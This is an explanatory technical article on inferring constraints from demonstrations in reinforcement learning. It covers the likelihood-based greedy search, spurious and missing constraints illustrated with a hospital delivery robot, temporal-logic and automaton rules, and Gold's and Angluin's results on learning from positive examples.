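# Spurious and overly permissive constraints learned from imperfect demonstrations

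## What does it mean to learn a constraint from demonstrations?

Constraint inference means working out which behaviour is off limits by studying a person or program that avoids it. This demonstrator, often called the "expert" in the literature, provides demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from doing a job acceptably. The inferred constraint is a rule that forbids certain states, actions or sequences of events, whatever reward they would bring. Researchers also call the problem inverse constraint learning or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and most of their work is intended for robots or cars.

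A demonstration contains only what somebody did, so the learner has to infer why everything else is absent. It can wrongly forbid something harmless because the demonstrator happened never to do it, or miss a real prohibition because the demonstrator never came close to breaking it.

### The formal setting

Nearly all of this work models a task as a Markov decision process M = (S, A, P, r), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, P gives the transition probabilities and r is the reward. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, for example minus one for every second a delivery takes. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π, r) is the average total reward from following π. An ordinary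 reinforcement learner searches for the policy that maximizes J(π, r).

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number, the cost c(s, a), and a limit ε on how much cost may build up:

maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ ε

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses that limit to separate hard constraints from soft ones. If ε is zero and costs are never negative, the constraint is hard and no run may incur any cost, as with a ban on entering an operating theatre. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft and some runs may incur costs as long as the average stays under the limit, as with a cap on average noise.

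In constraint inference, the learner receives the reward r and a set of demonstrations, and has to find the constraint c. It also needs a nominal model of how the demonstrator would behave if the unknown constraints did not exist. Without that model, the learner can't infer anything from the absence of a behavior in the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a generic model of a car that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the law, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. Their algorithm uses the difference between the generic model and the recorded driving as evidence, and picks the prohibitions that make the recorded driving most probable. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints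 without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, still assume a demonstrator who obeys the constraint and does about as well as it allows, but their learner no longer has to know in advance how the system moves.

### Three ways to write a constraint

The simplest learned constraint is a set of forbidden states or actions. Scobee and Sastry's learner can rule out a state, an action or a feature, meaning any property that several states and actions share. The set can also be expressed as a rule. *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) trained a network that can be converted into a readable rule, and on a small navigation task it returned "x < 10.9 and y > 7.6" as the forbidden part of the map. Other learners represent the set with an ordinary neural network, which can handle bigger problems but which a person can hardly read.

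Rules about order are hard to express as sets of forbidden states. Suppose a robot must wash at basin A before entering room B. The state "in room B" is the same whether or not the robot has washed, so unless somebody adds "has washed" to the state, the learner must either forbid room B altogether or let the robot enter without washing. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, tested several constraint learners of this kind on tasks where order matters, and attributed the learners' high violation rates to this limitation.

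A temporal-logic formula can hold such a rule. It is a precise statement about the order and timing of events, built from operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The washing rule reads:

(¬in_B) W wash_A

The formula means that the robot must stay out of room B as long as it has not washed at A. The W stands for "weak until". *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ordinary "until" also requires its second event to occur at some time. A robot that spent the whole day elsewhere and never washed would then break the rule. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (2025) also uses the weak form for its communication rules. According to *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025), every temporal-logic constraint splits into a safety part (something must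 never happen) and a liveness part (something must happen). The weak "until" keeps only the safety part of the ordinary "until".

The same rule can also be written as an automaton with three states. An automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it.

| Current state | Robot washes at A | Robot enters B | Anything else | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
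| Unwashed (start) | go to Washed | go to Violated | stay | 0 |
| Washed | stay | stay | stay | 0 |
| Violated (rejecting) | stay | stay | stay | 1 |

With ε at zero, a policy must never reach "Violated". The table requires one wash per run. To require a wash before every visit, a hospital would add an arrow from "Washed" back to "Unwashed" whenever the robot leaves room B.

Every formula over runs of finite length has an equivalent automaton, a standard result that *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) relies on. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, had already shown how to attach such an automaton to a learning agent. A translation function turns each step of the task into an event, the automaton moves, and its new state sets the cost. One of their rules forbids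 dithering, which they define in one dimension as moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. (They label the violating states "accepting" because the automaton is built to recognise violations, but this doesn't change the rule.) The agent observes the automaton's state along with the state of the world, which gives it the memory that a set of states alone lacks. Cho and colleagues use the same method for learned rules. Their program searches for a formula, converts it to an automaton and trains a policy on the combined state.

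### Why infer the rule, and why keep it apart from the reward

A kitchen robot should not break plates, whatever its chore. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use this example to argue that written rules fall short, because a rule like this is hard to express mathematically and the robot's owner can easily forget to mention something a human helper would already know.

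Even when people remember a rule, they may write it down incorrectly. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an instruction to visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write "eventually the kitchen, and after that eventually the office", which still permits an earlier trip to the office. The correct version adds "not the office until the kitchen", which has the same form as the washing rule. Automatic translation is reducing this problem. Schön and colleagues describe language models that turn plain instructions into formulas better than earlier methods did, and their own much smaller translator runs on a Raspberry Pi. But a translator needs an instruction to work from, and nobody states the plate rule.

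Inverse reinforcement learning recovers the reward an expert is pursuing, which roughly amounts to treating the prohibition as part of that reward. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) contrasts this with inverse constraint learning, which takes the reward as known and recovers the constraint.

A learned constraint and a learned penalty can lead to different behavior when the task changes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path runs through a certain spot and earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the expert always takes the detour. A learner can conclude that the spot is forbidden, or that crossing it carries a penalty of more than 1, say 1.5. Both conclusions fit the expert's behavior. If the detour then earns only 8, the agent with the constraint still takes it, but the agent with the penalty takes the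 shortest path, which earns 8.5 after the penalty.

That argument favours constraints only where the expert was obeying a prohibition. If the expert merely disliked the spot, a penalty was the better reading, and an agent that learns a constraint will refuse a harmless shortcut however much reward it gives up. Constraints also transfer between tasks more naturally than rewards do. Serving food and clearing the table have different goals, for example, but share the same limits on how to handle plates. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) extends the idea to demonstrators with different preferences. It groups their demonstrations, learns separate reward weights for each group and looks for the constraints they all share. Most methods instead assume a known reward, because otherwise, as Liu and colleagues point out, many pairings of reward and constraint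 explain the same behaviour.

### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a delivery robot to learn the building's rules from a month of porters' rounds. The robot's reward favours quick deliveries.

Two corridors of equal length connect the pharmacy to the wards, and both are open to everyone, but the porters always take the east one out of habit. The basement store is open too, but nobody ordered anything from it that month, so the recordings contain no trip downstairs. The isolation ward is closed to deliveries, but no porter had an errand there and no quick route leads through it, so the ban never affected the porters' routes. The ban on walking through the operating theatres did affect them, because the shortest way to the surgical ward runs through the theatres and the porters walk round them every time.

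The learner's nominal model predicts that porters will use the west corridor about half the time, go through the theatres often, visit the basement occasionally, and never enter the isolation ward. A learner that treats unexpected absence as avoidance will therefore ban the west corridor, the theatres and the basement when it sees no porters there. It will leave the isolation ward open, because the model already predicts that porters won't go there. A stricter learner that bans every unvisited place would correctly ban the isolation ward, but it would also ban much else.

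### Spurious and missing constraints

A spurious constraint is a learned prohibition on something that is in fact allowed, such as the robot's ban on the west corridor. A missing constraint is a real prohibition that the learned rule leaves out, such as the ban on the isolation ward. A rule with at least one missing constraint is overly permissive. If "forbidden" is the positive answer, a spurious constraint is a false positive and a missing constraint is a false negative. A rule can have both errors, as the robot's does.

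When the true rule is known, spurious and overly permissive constraints can be measured by counting. In a hospital divided into 200 squares, 30 are truly forbidden, 10 in the theatres and 20 in the isolation ward. The robot's learned rule forbids 50 squares, including the 10 in the theatres, 15 in the west corridor and 25 in the basement.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | correct bans ÷ all learned bans | 10/50 = 0.20 |
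| Recall | correct bans ÷ all real bans | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| False positive rate, usual meaning | spurious bans ÷ all permitted squares | 40/170 = 0.24 |
| False positive rate, as Scobee and Sastry use it | spurious bans ÷ all learned bans | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| Intersection over union | correct bans ÷ squares in either set | 10/70 = 0.14 |

Low precision means many spurious constraints, and low recall means many missing ones. The two false positive rates are easy to confuse when comparing papers. Scobee and Sastry report the share of selected constraints that are not real, which is one minus precision. For the same robot, this rate is 80 percent, while the other is 24 percent. False positives are harder to count for soft constraints, which come in degrees. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) counts a false positive only where no true constraint exists and the predicted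 probability exceeds the true one by more than a set margin.

Intersection over union is popular because it gives a single number, but that number combines the two errors. Baert and colleagues' readable rule scored 0.86. Zhang and colleagues' method averages 0.707 over four simulated mazes, against 0.425 for the main earlier method they compare it with. Neither figure shows whether the learned region was too large or too small. In the maze comparison, Zhang and colleagues mark the top-scoring 15 percent of squares as unsafe for every method, so all the learned regions are the same size and the score mostly reflects whether they are in the right place.

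Researchers compare formulas by the behaviour they allow, since formulas have no squares to count. In one navigation task from Cho and colleagues, the true rule was to stay at least 0.25 away from blue regions until coming within 0.08 of a green one, and to avoid red throughout. The learned formula set these distances at 0.267 and 0.081. It therefore forbade a thin strip of harmless ground around the blue regions and lifted the ban slightly too early. Among runs that satisfied the learned formula, 1.3 percent broke the true one.

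Outside a simulator, there is usually no true map to compare the learned rule with, so the only way to find its errors is to use it and watch what happens. Spurious constraints show up as lost reward, because the robot takes longer than it should or gives up when a trolley blocks the east corridor. Missing constraints show up as violations, but only if a nurse sees them or an alarm goes off. In published experiments, the simulator detects violations.

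Papers also define violation rates differently. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the probability that a run contains a violation, and also reports the reward collected before the first violation. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) divides the number of violating time steps by the total number of time steps. If every delivery takes 100 steps and spends one of them in the isolation ward, the violation rate is 100 percent by the first definition and 1 percent by the second.

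Neither number measures the learned rule alone, because both also depend on the program that follows it. Zhang and colleagues gave a planner the true map, and it still spent between 1.8 and 6 percent of its time in forbidden space in three of the four mazes, because the controller clipped corners. A low violation rate can also mean that the agent accomplished little. One imitation learner in their comparison violated the constraint in 0.1 percent of steps in one maze but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points. High reward is ambiguous too, and Cho and colleagues treat a score above the expert's as a sign that the agent has violated a constraint.

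Both measures also capture only the errors that the robot's errands happen to expose. Until someone addresses a parcel to the isolation ward, that missing constraint doesn't reduce reward or cause a violation.

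## How does an algorithm infer a prohibition from what experts avoid?

The hospital robot's learner banned the places where its nominal model predicted porters but the recordings showed none. Doing this numerically requires a probability for every possible run and a measure of how much each ban improves the match with the recordings. Scobee and Sastry provided both in a method they released in 2019 and published in 2020. It handles only small tasks with known rules of movement, but many later constraint learners use the same reasoning.

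### From rewards to probabilities

The method borrows its picture of the demonstrator from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The demonstrator usually does well but not perfectly, and the probability of a run ξ grows exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R(ξ)) over every possible run, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The original formula also multiplies the reward by a factor β. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the demonstrator chooses the best run more reliably. Scobee and Sastry include β in the reward, so the scale of the reward determines how reliably the demonstrator is assumed to choose the best run.

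A constraint set C gives every run that breaks it a probability of zero. The sum shrinks to Z(C), which covers only the surviving runs, and each of those becomes more probable. For a set D of n independent demonstrations, the likelihood is

P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξₙ)) / Z(C)ⁿ

as long as no demonstration breaks C. If even one does, the likelihood is zero, so a single slip by an expert removes a real prohibition from consideration.

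The rewards in the numerator are given and don't depend on C, so the learner can raise the likelihood only by making Z(C) smaller. This means banning behavior with as much total nominal probability as possible, without banning anything an expert did. If all constraint sets are equally probable beforehand, the set with the highest likelihood is also the most probable given the demonstrations.

Suppose a porter can get from the pharmacy to the surgical ward by five routes, and the reward is minus the number of minutes.

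| Route | Minutes | exp(reward) | Nominal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the operating theatres | 4 | 0.0183 | 55.8% |
| East corridor | 5 | 0.0067 | 20.5% |
| West corridor | 5 | 0.0067 | 20.5% |
| Down through the basement | 7 | 0.0009 | 2.8% |
| Through the isolation ward | 9 | 0.0001 | 0.4% |

The porters always take the east corridor. With no constraints, the model gives each of their trips a probability of 20.5 percent. A ban on the theatres raises that to 46.4 percent, while a ban on the isolation ward raises it only to 20.6 percent. The ban on the theatres therefore explains the porters' trips better.

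Chou, Berenson and Ozay had used a similar idea in 2018. They reasoned that if a demonstrator passes up a better path, something on that path must be prohibited. Their method could list the possible constraints, but Scobee and Sastry point out that it had no principled way to rank them. The likelihood ranks state, action and feature constraints on the same scale.

### How much one absence counts

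Let p be the nominal probability that a run breaks a candidate constraint at least once. One visit to a forbidden place rules out the whole run, so repeat visits don't change p. Ziebart's algorithm counts expected visits, so a porter who paced the same corridor five times would count five times. Scobee and Sastry changed it to track the share of runs that ever touch each state, action or feature.

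Banning the candidate removes a fraction p of the sum, which leaves Z(C) = Z(1 − p). Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, write this step out. Dividing the likelihood with the ban by the likelihood without it cancels the rewards:

P(D | C) / P(D | no constraint) = (Z / Z(C))ⁿ = (1 − p)⁻ⁿ

If the model without the ban predicts that 30 percent of runs will break the rule, and ten demonstrations all comply, adding the ban multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by 0.7⁻¹⁰, or about 35. If the model predicts that only 1 percent of runs will break it, the factor is 0.99⁻¹⁰, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence for the ban. It would then take about 355 compliant runs to reach a factor of 35.

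The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that n demonstrators who were free to break the rule would all happen not to. When this chance is small, coincidence is a poor explanation. But p comes from the nominal model, so the calculation is only as good as that model. The west corridor has p = 20.5 percent, so ten trips that avoid it multiply the likelihood of a ban by about 10, even though the porters avoid it purely out of habit.

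A likelihood ratio is also not yet the probability that a constraint exists. Stocking and colleagues convert one into the other with Bayes' rule. If P₀ is the probability of the constraint before anyone looks at the demonstrations, then afterwards it is

P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − P₀))

(The paper by Stocking and colleagues has a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule needs a plus.) Starting from P₀ = 10 percent, ten compliant runs raise the probability that the constraint exists to 80 percent when p = 0.3, but only to 11 percent when p = 0.01. The formula assumes that the candidate the algorithm has picked is the only possible constraint. Stocking and colleagues found that without this assumption, the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

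### Why the best unrestricted answer forbids everything unseen

Adding a ban that no demonstration breaks either raises the likelihood, by removing runs from Z(C), or leaves it unchanged because it removes none. Scobee and Sastry point out that a learner that may forbid any set of state-action pairs will therefore reach the highest possible likelihood by forbidding every pair that is missing from the demonstrations.

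In the table of routes, this would leave only the east corridor. Each recorded trip would then have a probability of 100 percent, the highest any rule could give it. Across the whole hospital, the robot could only repeat the porters' trips or splice pieces of them together. It would have to treat as closed every doorway that no porter happened to use.

So the learner can't choose a rule by likelihood alone. An engineer can restrict it to a library of plausible constraints, such as sets of unsafe states calculated from the physics of the system. This works if the true constraint is in the library. An engineer can also penalise the number of forbidden items. Liu and colleagues do this by maximising log P(removed runs) − α|C|, where |C| is the number of forbidden items and α is a weight that someone has to choose.

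Finding the best set of bans under a size penalty can mean comparing every possible combination. A hospital with 200 squares has 2²⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁶⁰. Scobee and Sastry avoid this search by adding one constraint at a time and stopping early.

### The greedy search and its threshold

Their algorithm starts with no constraints and works like this:

1. Discard every candidate that some demonstration breaks.
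2. Calculate p for each remaining candidate, using the nominal model with all the bans so far.
3. Pick the candidate with the largest p.
4. If the ban improves the fit by more than a threshold d, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The search is "greedy" because it adds the best single ban each round and never revises earlier choices. Scobee and Sastry prove that after i rounds, the chosen bans remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i bans would have removed. That is 75 percent for two bans and 70 percent for three, and it never falls below 63 percent. The guarantee covers only how much probability the bans remove, so a spurious ban counts towards it as much as a correct one.

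For the fit in step 4, Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded runs:

D = Σ P_D(ξ) ln(P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ))

Here P_D(ξ) is the share of demonstrations that follow run ξ, and P_C(ξ) is the probability the model gives that run under the current bans. The method uses the divergence instead of the likelihood because the likelihood of a set of demonstrations depends on how many there are, while the divergence depends only on their proportions.

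The choice has a large consequence. A new ban divides the model's probability for every demonstrated run by the same 1 − p, so it lowers the divergence by exactly

−ln(1 − p)

The algorithm adds a ban only if p, the share of nominal runs that would break it, is greater than 1 − e⁻ᵈ, where d is a set threshold. Scobee and Sastry used d = 0.1 in both of their experiments, so the algorithm rejected any constraint that fewer than about 9.5 percent of nominal runs would break.

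The fall in divergence does not depend on the number of demonstrations. Suppose a real prohibition has p = 5 percent and all 200 demonstrations comply with it. The prohibition makes the demonstrations about 28,500 times more likely, which is overwhelming evidence by most standards. But the divergence falls by only 0.051, so the algorithm leaves the prohibition out, and it would do the same after a million demonstrations. The threshold sets a minimum for how much a rule must change the predicted behaviour, however strong the evidence for it.

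Extra demonstrations help against spurious constraints because step 1 stops the algorithm from banning a harmless place once any expert has walked through it. If each expert visits that place with the probability p that the model predicts, the chance that all n experts miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below e⁻ᵈⁿ for any place that clears the threshold. The table shows the chance for a harmless place that only just clears it.

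| Threshold d | Smallest p the algorithm can ban | Chance that 10 runs all miss it | Chance that 100 runs all miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 39.3% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 2.0 | 86.5% | practically zero | practically zero |

Spurious constraints are most likely when the threshold is low and there are few demonstrations. A high threshold protects against them, but the algorithm can then find only prohibitions that directly block what the experts would otherwise do.

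Here is what the algorithm does with the porters' trips to the surgical ward at d = 0.1:

| Round | Best candidate | p under the current bans | Drop in divergence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operating theatres | 55.8% | 0.82 | ban |
| 2 | West corridor | 46.4% | 0.62 | ban |
| 3 | Basement | 11.7% | 0.12 | ban |
| 4 | Isolation ward | 1.8% | 0.02 | stop |

This gives the robot one correct ban and two spurious ones, and leaves one out. The basement started with p = 2.8 percent, far too low to clear the threshold. But with the theatres and the west corridor closed, the model predicted that more porters would go through the basement, so their absence became stronger evidence of a ban. The spurious ban on the west corridor therefore helped to produce the one on the basement.

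One recorded trip through the west corridor would have prevented both. The algorithm would have discarded the west corridor in step 1, the basement's p would have reached only 6.3 percent, and the search would have stopped with only the theatres.

The inferred bans also depend on the scale of the reward. If the penalty per minute were doubled, the model would predict that porters avoid slow routes more consistently. The basement's p in round 3 would then be 1.8 percent, and the algorithm would leave the basement open. It would still ban the west corridor, because that corridor is exactly as fast as the east one.

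### The grid and the obstacle

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. An agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by the shortest path, moving one cell at a time in any of eight directions. Some cells had a "green" or "blue" feature. The true world contained forbidden states, actions and features, and the learner received 100 demonstrations from simulated agents that obeyed every prohibition.

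At d = 0.1 the algorithm selected feature, action and state constraints, in that order, and they matched real ones. It never learned that the diagonal move up and left was forbidden. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner has almost no reason to make that move, so its absence was unsurprising, and more demonstrations of the same journey would not have helped. The move remained a candidate to the end because no demonstration contained it, but the threshold calculation implies that fewer than 9.5 percent of the runs the model then predicted included it.

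Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten independent draws for each setting. Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations both raised the share of selected constraints that were false. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the divergence could become very small while the share of false constraints was high. The learner was moving towards forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations, which fits them perfectly. A close fit to the demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a learned rule is correct.

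In the other experiment, sixteen volunteers walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal around an obstacle on the floor, and Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into squares one foot wide. They had recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so they could learn the reward from those instead of guessing at a nominal model. This is a stronger starting point than a generic model of how people walk. Ordinary habits would show up in both sets of recordings, so any difference between the two is more likely to come from the obstacle.

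The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but missed some of its squares and banned three squares that were free. Scobee and Sastry explain that banning the squares it did find already made paths through the rest of the obstacle unlikely. Each new ban pushes the predicted paths further away, so the p of the remaining squares falls until it no longer clears the threshold. The missed squares hardly matter for the same walk, but a robot that started from another side of the room might still cut across one.

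They add that a lower threshold would be needed to catch those squares, at the risk of adding more spurious ones. But no threshold could have given the right answer here, because the threshold determines only when the search stops, not the order in which it picks candidates. A lower threshold would have kept the three free squares on the list and added more squares, while a higher one could only have shortened the list, leaving out even more of the obstacle.

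Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), the 2026 algorithm that learns from demonstrators with different preferences, still uses the same search and threshold. In one test in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, ten simulated runs came from a walker who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water. MOCI correctly banned the water but also banned some dry cells that neither walker had visited. Over 50 repetitions at a threshold of 0.05, its average precision was 0.87 and its average recall 0.96, and it banned about 2 percent of the permitted cells.

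MOCI measures fit by the log-likelihood. When all the demonstrators share one set of preferences, each ban raises it by −n ln(1 − p), where n is the number of demonstrations and p is the share of predicted runs that would cross the banned cell. A fixed threshold would therefore become easier to pass with every extra demonstration, so the algorithm divides by n, which gives Scobee and Sastry's rule. False positives were highest with a single demonstration and then levelled off, and a threshold of 2.0 gave the fewest. But with one group of demonstrators, that threshold allows a ban only on cells that more than 86 percent of predicted runs would cross, so it will also miss most real walls that are not directly in the way.

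### Random outcomes and continuous motion

Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain. It assigns a probability to the whole run, so when outcomes are random, it treats a lucky slip on a wet floor as the expert's choice. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaces it with a version based on causal entropy, in which the probability of each action depends only on what the demonstrator could know at that moment.

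They also had to redefine constraints, because nobody on a slippery floor can guarantee that they will never end up in a forbidden cell. Their constraints instead limit the probability that an action leads there, and the learner must infer this limit too. Lowering the limit never reduces the likelihood of the demonstrations as long as they respect it, so the algorithm picks the lowest limit that the demonstrations and the movement rules allow. An expert who would have accepted a 20 percent risk but never needed to take more than 5 percent will look more cautious than they are.

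In one test, each move on a grid had a 10 percent chance of going in a random other direction, and the learner saw 100 demonstrations. The first few constraints it inferred sharply raised the likelihood of the demonstrations, but the gains shrank after the fourth. The fifth constraint was real, but the sixth was spurious and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered. The learner missed real constraints beyond that edge.

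In continuous tasks, variables such as a car's speed and steering angle can take infinitely many values, so no algorithm can score them one by one. Stocking and colleagues kept the original method and divided the continuous space into cells. They tested this on a simulated pendulum with 100 candidate regions, each covering a range of angles and speeds. After nine demonstrations, the true constraint was among the five most likely candidates. They made the regions the same size because more runs pass through a large region than a small one, so a large region can rank higher simply because of its size.

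Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that gives each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean "allowed". Training alternates between two steps. First, a policy learns to maximize reward under the current constraint. Then the network raises its numbers for what the experts did and lowers them for what the policy did. If the policy finds a high-reward shortcut that experts never take, the shortcut's numbers fall and it becomes forbidden. The method estimates the sum Z(C) from sampled runs, so it needs only a simulator, not a table of transition probabilities.

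A network can also forbid everything absent from the demonstrations, so Anwar and colleagues add a penalty that pushes its outputs towards 1 (allowed), which serves the same purpose as the size penalty. Liu and colleagues describe another source of spurious constraints in this kind of training. The policy and the experts often pass through the same states, so the network receives those states as examples of both allowed and forbidden behaviour and can misclassify safe ones as forbidden.

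All of these methods return a single best rule. The Bayesian method in the Berkeley thesis *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* instead returns a probability distribution over possible constraints. A robot can then ask someone or take another route when the distribution leaves it uncertain whether the basement is off limits. The method also works with random outcomes, imperfect experts and fragments of demonstrations.

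A policy trained against a half-learned constraint may break the real one while it explores. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their 2026 method by using the demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves near the expert's paths. They use this model to generate nearby paths that would have earned more reward, and treat those paths as examples of forbidden behaviour. Chou and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2018, but in the 2026 method the higher-reward paths exist only inside the learned model, so no real robot has to try them.

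## Why can the same demonstrations support both a strict and a loose rule?

A hospital map has a limited number of squares that a rule could ban, but there are infinitely many formulas and automata, and infinitely many of them fit any finite set of demonstrations. The loosest is the formula "true", which every run satisfies, and the strictest is a formula that accepts only the recorded runs. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason.

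More demonstrations can show that a candidate rule is too strict, because an acceptable run may break it. They can't show that a rule is too loose, because a loose rule accepts every acceptable run. That takes a negative example, a run that somebody has labelled as a violation, and people avoid recording violations such as a robot hitting a patient. The learner therefore needs another basis for choosing among the rules that fit the demonstrations, and that basis largely determines which errors it makes.

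### Two traces and four automata

Let *a* mean that the robot washes at basin A, and *b* that it enters room B. The learner has two recorded traces (sequences of events), *ab* and *aab*. The true rule is still that the robot must not enter room B before its first wash. The four automata below accept both traces. Their state counts include the rejecting state, where failed traces end.

| Accepted traces | States | Wrongly forbids | Wrongly allows |
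|---|---|---|---|
| Only *ab* and *aab* | 5 | *aaab* (a third wash) | nothing |
| One or more *a*'s, then *b* | 4 | *abb* (a second entry) | nothing |
| Any number of *a*'s, even none, then *b* | 3 | *abb* | *b* (entry without washing) |
| Everything | 1 | nothing | *b* |

Merging two states of the five-state automaton produces the four-state one. The robot may enter after one wash or two, so a learner can treat "washed once" and "washed twice" as the same state. A further wash then leads back to that state, which removes the limit on washing.

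Merging the start state into it as well gives the three-state automaton. Neither trace rules out this merge, because neither shows what happens when the robot enters first. The first merge removed a spurious constraint, but this one removes the real rule. The resulting automaton is too strict about second entries and too loose about washing.

Which automaton is best depends on facts outside the traces. If soap were scarce and the hospital allowed at most two washes and one entry per run, the five-state automaton would be correct and the four-state one would be overly permissive.

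### What Gold and Angluin proved

E. Mark Gold studied this kind of problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). A language here is a set of traces, such as all the traces that a rule allows. The learner receives an endless list that contains only traces from the true language and eventually includes all of them. After each trace, it names a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the true language, even if it never detects that it has succeeded.

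Gold proved that if a class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can succeed on every language in the class. Roy and colleagues note that this result covers automata and temporal-logic formulas over finite traces.

In the washing example, let *a* be a wash and *b* an entry, and suppose a learner could identify every finite language. If we show it only *ab*, it must eventually output the language containing just that trace, since that might be the true one. We then add *aab* until it outputs the language with just those two traces, then add *aaab*, and so on. Over the whole sequence, the learner receives every trace with one or more washes followed by an entry, which is a fair presentation of an infinite language, but it changes its answer infinitely often and so never settles on that language.

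The theorem concerns exact identification of every language in a class from traces alone. Any single rule can still be learned, since a program that always outputs "wash before entering" is correct whenever that is the rule. The theorem doesn't cover learners that also know the demonstrator's reward or how the system moves, and it doesn't give an error rate for a given number of demonstrations.

Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980). Take a family of non-empty languages L₁, L₂, … for which a single program can decide whether any given trace belongs to any given Lᵢ. A learner can identify the whole family in Gold's sense if and only if some procedure can list, for each i, the members of a finite set Tᵢ such that

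Tᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ, and no Lⱼ in the family satisfies Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ ⊊ Lᵢ

The set Tᵢ is a "tell-tale" for Lᵢ. Once the learner has seen all of it, no stricter language in the family still fits.

If the family includes every automaton's language, "one or more washes, then an entry" has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of its traces, some automaton accepts exactly those traces. If the automata can have at most four states, *ab* and *aab* are a tell-tale. Any automaton within that limit that accepts both must also accept either all of *aaab*, *aaaab* and so on, or some trace of a different form. For a fixed set of events, a limit on states leaves finitely many languages, and every finite family meets Angluin's condition.

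This offers limited reassurance for constraint inference, because Gold's list eventually includes every acceptable trace and experts' demonstrations don't. A porter in a hurry may never wash and then walk away, or enter the room twice, although both are allowed. If the demonstrations never include such traces, collecting more won't satisfy Gold's assumption.

### The smallest formula

The simplest way to choose a rule is to take the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods for learning temporal-logic formulas, that this always gives "true" when the demonstrations include only acceptable runs. That formula allows every run, so it leaves out every real prohibition.

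A preference for short formulas works better when the learner also has negative examples, since even one of them rules out the formula "true". The preference then guards against the opposite error, overfitting. Without it, a learner could separate the good runs from the bad ones by listing the first event at which each pair differs, which would fit the examples perfectly but generalise badly. Most methods need negative examples as well as positive ones, including ten of the twelve entries in Neider and Roy's comparison table. The other two, by Roy and colleagues and by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, add a second criterion to size.

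### The strongest rule within a size bound

Roy and colleagues look for a rule that allows as little as possible. That goal alone would produce a rule that allows only the recorded traces, so they also limit the rule's size. Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed this combination for automata in 2018, and Roy and colleagues extended it to formulas. For automata, their search needed about a seventh as many rounds as the earlier method but took about as long.

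For automata, their algorithm starts with the one-state automaton that accepts everything. It then uses a logic solver to look for an automaton with at most n states that accepts all the demonstrations but a strictly smaller set of traces than the current one. It repeats this until no such automaton exists. Several automata can tie, because each may forbid a trace that another allows, and the algorithm returns only one of them.

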